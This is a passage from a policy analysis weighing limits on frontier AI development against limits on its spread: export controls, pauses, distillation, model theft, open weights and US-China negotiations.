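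With neither restriction, defences are the only protection. Restricting only spread would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running its own model. Restricting only development would not stop a terrorist who had already downloaded Kimi K3 from using it. Developers could also keep publishing models trained just below the limit, and these models would improve as training methods became more efficient.

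The United States is currently between the first two regimes. It restricts chip exports and has sometimes restricted hosted models, but developers can still publish weights.

### Using a protected lead to slow down

Amodei argues that controls on the spread of AI would make it safer to slow development. In his November essay, quoted by The National, he wrote that the United States could "get the best of both worlds" by combining regulation at home with strong export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He would also block China's remote use of data centres, protect weights and algorithmic secrets, and crack down on distillation. A country with a long lead could then use part of it to work on safety without falling behind.

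He said in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, for example, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. He added that the plan might be futile.

The lead is now much shorter than two years. Amodei estimates that it is rarely more than six to twelve months, and a quarter of that is between six weeks and three months. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks fits within that quarter, but the extra year or two of alignment work that he wanted in September would fit only if export controls first lengthened the lead. Amodei expects his measures to widen it significantly "over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'*, 2026). But he also thinks AI may be able to build its own successors in the near future, so the longer lead could come too late.

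Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even a somewhat longer lead would not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead.

American companies might also use a protected lead to develop AI faster. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policy came to aim both to slow China and to help American companies pursue human-level AI. The companies did not slow down in the four years after the chip controls began.

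One reason is that the leading American laboratories compete with each other as well as with China. Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart, and Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that keeping Anthropic's Mythos from the public from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Keeping chips from China does not reduce the competition between American laboratories.

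Amodei proposes a legal speed limit for every American frontier developer, which would deal with the domestic race if Congress passed it. But his proposal is only an outline, while Congress is close to passing the three chip bills. The United States may therefore protect its lead well before it requires developers to use that lead for safety work.

China might respond to a larger American lead by racing harder. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide that advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage a project that seems close to total dominance, so a growing lead might not give its holder time to work on safety undisturbed.

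### How much of the lead a slowdown would cost

Chinese developers learn from American models, so slowing American companies might slow Chinese ones too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader. Chinese companies can distil American models, copy methods that have already worked, and wait for training materials to get cheaper.

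The article cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead. Epoch AI measured the actual gap at about seven months, but it used public release dates, which leave out the time American companies keep models to themselves.

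These figures also give a rough idea of what a cut in computing power would do. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months of progress. If every American laboratory gave up half its computing power, the seven-month lead would shrink by less than half, but the frontier would also be delayed by only about three months.

Controls on spread could limit what Chinese companies learn from American ones, so that a slowdown would use up a smaller share of the American lead. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If such measures worked completely, the ChinaTalk article's estimates imply that China would eventually be 13 or 14 months behind, and a six-month pause would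 use up less than half of that lead.

Such safeguards probably won't work completely. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards, and a company can't hide everything a coding model does, because the model takes many of its actions on the customer's computer. Coding is also one of the abilities that matter most for building AI and for hacking.

### A six-month pause with a four-month lag

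A pause gives defenders more time only if it also delays the developers of open models. Suppose American developers stop training for six months, while developers of open models, who are four months behind, carry on. Suppose also that without the pause, an American model would have gained a dangerous new hacking ability in month 3 and an open model in month 7. With the pause, the American model doesn't gain it until month 9, two months after the open model.

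The open developers can learn from existing American models until they catch up in month 4. What happens next depends on how well they can advance on their own.

| Open developers' speed after drawing level | Their position when the pause ends | Open model gains the new ability | Extra time for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Two months ahead | Month 7 | None |
| Half as fast | One month ahead | Month 10 | Three months |
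| Stopped until the Americans are four months ahead again | Level | Month 13 | Six months |

In the first case, the pause leaves defenders worse off. Attackers can download the new ability in month 7, as they could have without a pause, but defenders lose the four months in which an American company could have let them use it privately, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In the third case, defenders keep that four-month head start and gain six months to prepare.

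The second case is probably closest to the truth, since IFP's estimate suggests that Chinese developers depend on American ones heavily but not completely. If the lag were seven months instead of four, the open developers would still be a month behind when the pause ended.

A pause wouldn't delay abilities the leading models already had when it began, because open models would have them by month 4 in all three cases. But if the pause delayed the next set of abilities, software maintainers would have longer to fix the flaws that Project Glasswing has already found.

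The ChinaTalk article also discusses an alternative in which American companies keep training but delay each model's release by six months. Chinese developers would then have older models to learn from, so the American lead might survive or even grow, and selected defenders could use the new models in the meantime. This would restrict spread without slowing development, so it would not reduce the danger inside the laboratories. It might increase that danger, because companies would use more capable models internally for longer before most outsiders could examine them.

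### Theft and building elsewhere

A limit on development is much less useful if rivals can steal the models it covers. If a rival with enough chips stole the leading model's weights on the first day of a six-month pause and advanced as fast as the Americans had before it, the rival would be six months ahead when the pause ended. The pause would also make theft more attractive, because the stolen model would take longer to go out of date.

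But a company can use a pause to improve its security. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Dozens of engineers who were improving the models' abilities now do work such as security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are moving to such work too. Smaller research projects continue, so the company hasn't entirely stopped advancing.

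Outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. A rival government has little reason to slow down in response to a pause it can't verify. Chip tracking and data-centre inspections could help make such a pause verifiable.

Developers could also get around a national limit by building elsewhere. Chris McGuire describes a possible example in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, using data illicitly obtained from leading American laboratories. If that is true, the company evaded both the chip controls and the controls on hosted models.

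An American pause could make such evasion easier. Companies that no longer needed all their chips for training might sell or rent out the surplus, and a developer might move its project to a country without a limit. A country that pauses alone therefore needs chip controls more than a country that continues to build AI.

Even perfect control of American chips might not be enough to limit AI development worldwide. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, mentions a capable Chinese model from June 2026 that was reportedly trained on Chinese-made chips. If China can train such models on its own chips at scale, a worldwide limit will need its consent.

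### What limits on spread cost other people

Restricting spread concentrates power in the companies allowed to hold the best models. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, which wants to help set the industry's pace, is also winning the commercial race. His concern about companies regulating themselves also applies to access, because a company that decides who may use its model can favour its own customers and partners.

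Smaller companies rely on open models to avoid this dependence. In July 2026 the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter opposing restrictions on foreign open models. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, the letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The respondents came from Y Combinator's network, so they may not be typical. The survey also doesn't show that start-ups need models with dangerous biological skills, and a narrow ban on publishing such models would barely affect most start-ups.

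Restricting development alone might reduce the concentration of power, since smaller companies could catch up with leaders that had reached the limit. Restricting both development and spread would probably concentrate power most, because the companies that already had the best models could keep them while nobody else could lawfully build or download an equivalent. A government that wanted both restrictions would therefore have a particularly strong reason to regulate these companies' prices and access terms.

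Limits on spread also hinder outside safety research. A researcher with the weights can examine a model's internals or retrain it to see how its behaviour changes, whereas a customer of a hosted model usually sees only its answers. Embedded evaluators could do some of this work, but there would be far fewer of them than university researchers. As a compromise, Özcan and colleagues propose that how openly a developer can release a model should depend on how safe it has been shown to be. Most research could then continue on less dangerous models, but outside research on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models would suffer most.

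For allied countries, the main drawback is dependence on whoever controls the models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they were built, 23 used an existing open-weight model for at least some of their work, and the other 17 started from scratch.

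Many of these open models are Chinese. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model partly funded by a government programme, uses DeepSeek V3 as its base. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes China's October draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. Countries such as Japan and Singapore could keep the weights they had already downloaded, but they might not get the next version. According to Shivam, China's ministry says foreigners could still use certain AI services online. However, the Chinese companies running those services could cut them off. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing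 is showing that it could stop the supply but is not actually stopping it.

Foreign customers can't fully rely on American hosted models, as they learned when Washington restricted access to Fable 5. But the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically.

An ally that fears losing access has a good reason to train its own models. Doing so would protect its independence, but it would also give thieves more targets and create more developers who might publish dangerous weights. Guaranteeing access for allied governments and vetted companies could therefore make limits on spread easier to maintain.

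### Which target governments could agree on

The United States and China share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in its unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University discuss how their governments might cooperate on this.

Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, proposes common safety guidelines, shared information about people who try to misuse models, and emergency communication channels. Common guidelines would make it harder for attackers to seek out the country whose models have the weakest safeguards. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese participants, separates the two kinds of restriction, saying the aim should be to limit non-state actors' access to the most dangerous abilities, "not to constrain each other's AI development".

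That agreement might not extend to open weights. Another Chinese participant, Qi Haotian, wants cooperation on specific dangerous uses but warns that broad limits on the spread of AI could hold back poorer countries. China also has a diplomatic interest in sharing its models. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Shanghai-based organisation for AI cooperation, which Homeland Security News Wire expects to help spread Chinese AI abroad. The two governments might therefore agree on safeguards for hosted models but not on a ban on publishing weights. Attackers could then remove the safeguards from any model they downloaded.

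An agreement to restrict the spread of AI would also be hard to verify. Michael O'Hanlon, another Brookings contributor, points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprint that makes some weapons easier to control. But each government would have its own reason to comply, even if nobody was checking.

A limit on development would be easier to verify because frontier training needs large data centres. But each government would have more to gain from cheating, so the limit would need much more intrusive inspections than an agreement to share information about terrorists.

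The official talks haven't yet led to a limit of either kind. On 25 September, Washington and Beijing agreed to start a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in remarks reported by Arab48 that before the summit the two sides had discussed both uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors.

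In November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could eventually support limits on either development or spread, but so far the countries have only committed to talk.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that for the incident channel to work, both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to report to each other. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows. Zheng says the first official AI dialogue, in May 2024, had no substantive outcome, though the two presidents later agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

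Neither the US nor the Chinese government currently seems interested in a joint slowdown. Trump said calls for his administration to slow AI development were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's foreign ministry called Amodei's September essay counterproductive, and the state-run Global Times dismissed it as a Cold War playbook.

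Amodei's essay shows how limits on spread can make an agreement on development harder to reach. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang, quoted by Sputnik, considers these aims contradictory. The United States could reconcile the two by offering to relax the controls in return for a limit it could verify. But China has little reason to accept a slowdown if the controls stay in place and leave it permanently behind.

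Lifland would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. Pausing first makes American intentions easier to believe, but the United States would give up some of its lead before China had agreed to anything.

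China may be less determined to race than many Americans assume. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan argued that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout the economy, such as in factories and hospitals, and are not trying to build human-level AI. If he is right, a limit on only the most advanced systems would interfere with China's plans much less than one that also restricted ordinary uses, though its army and security services might still object.
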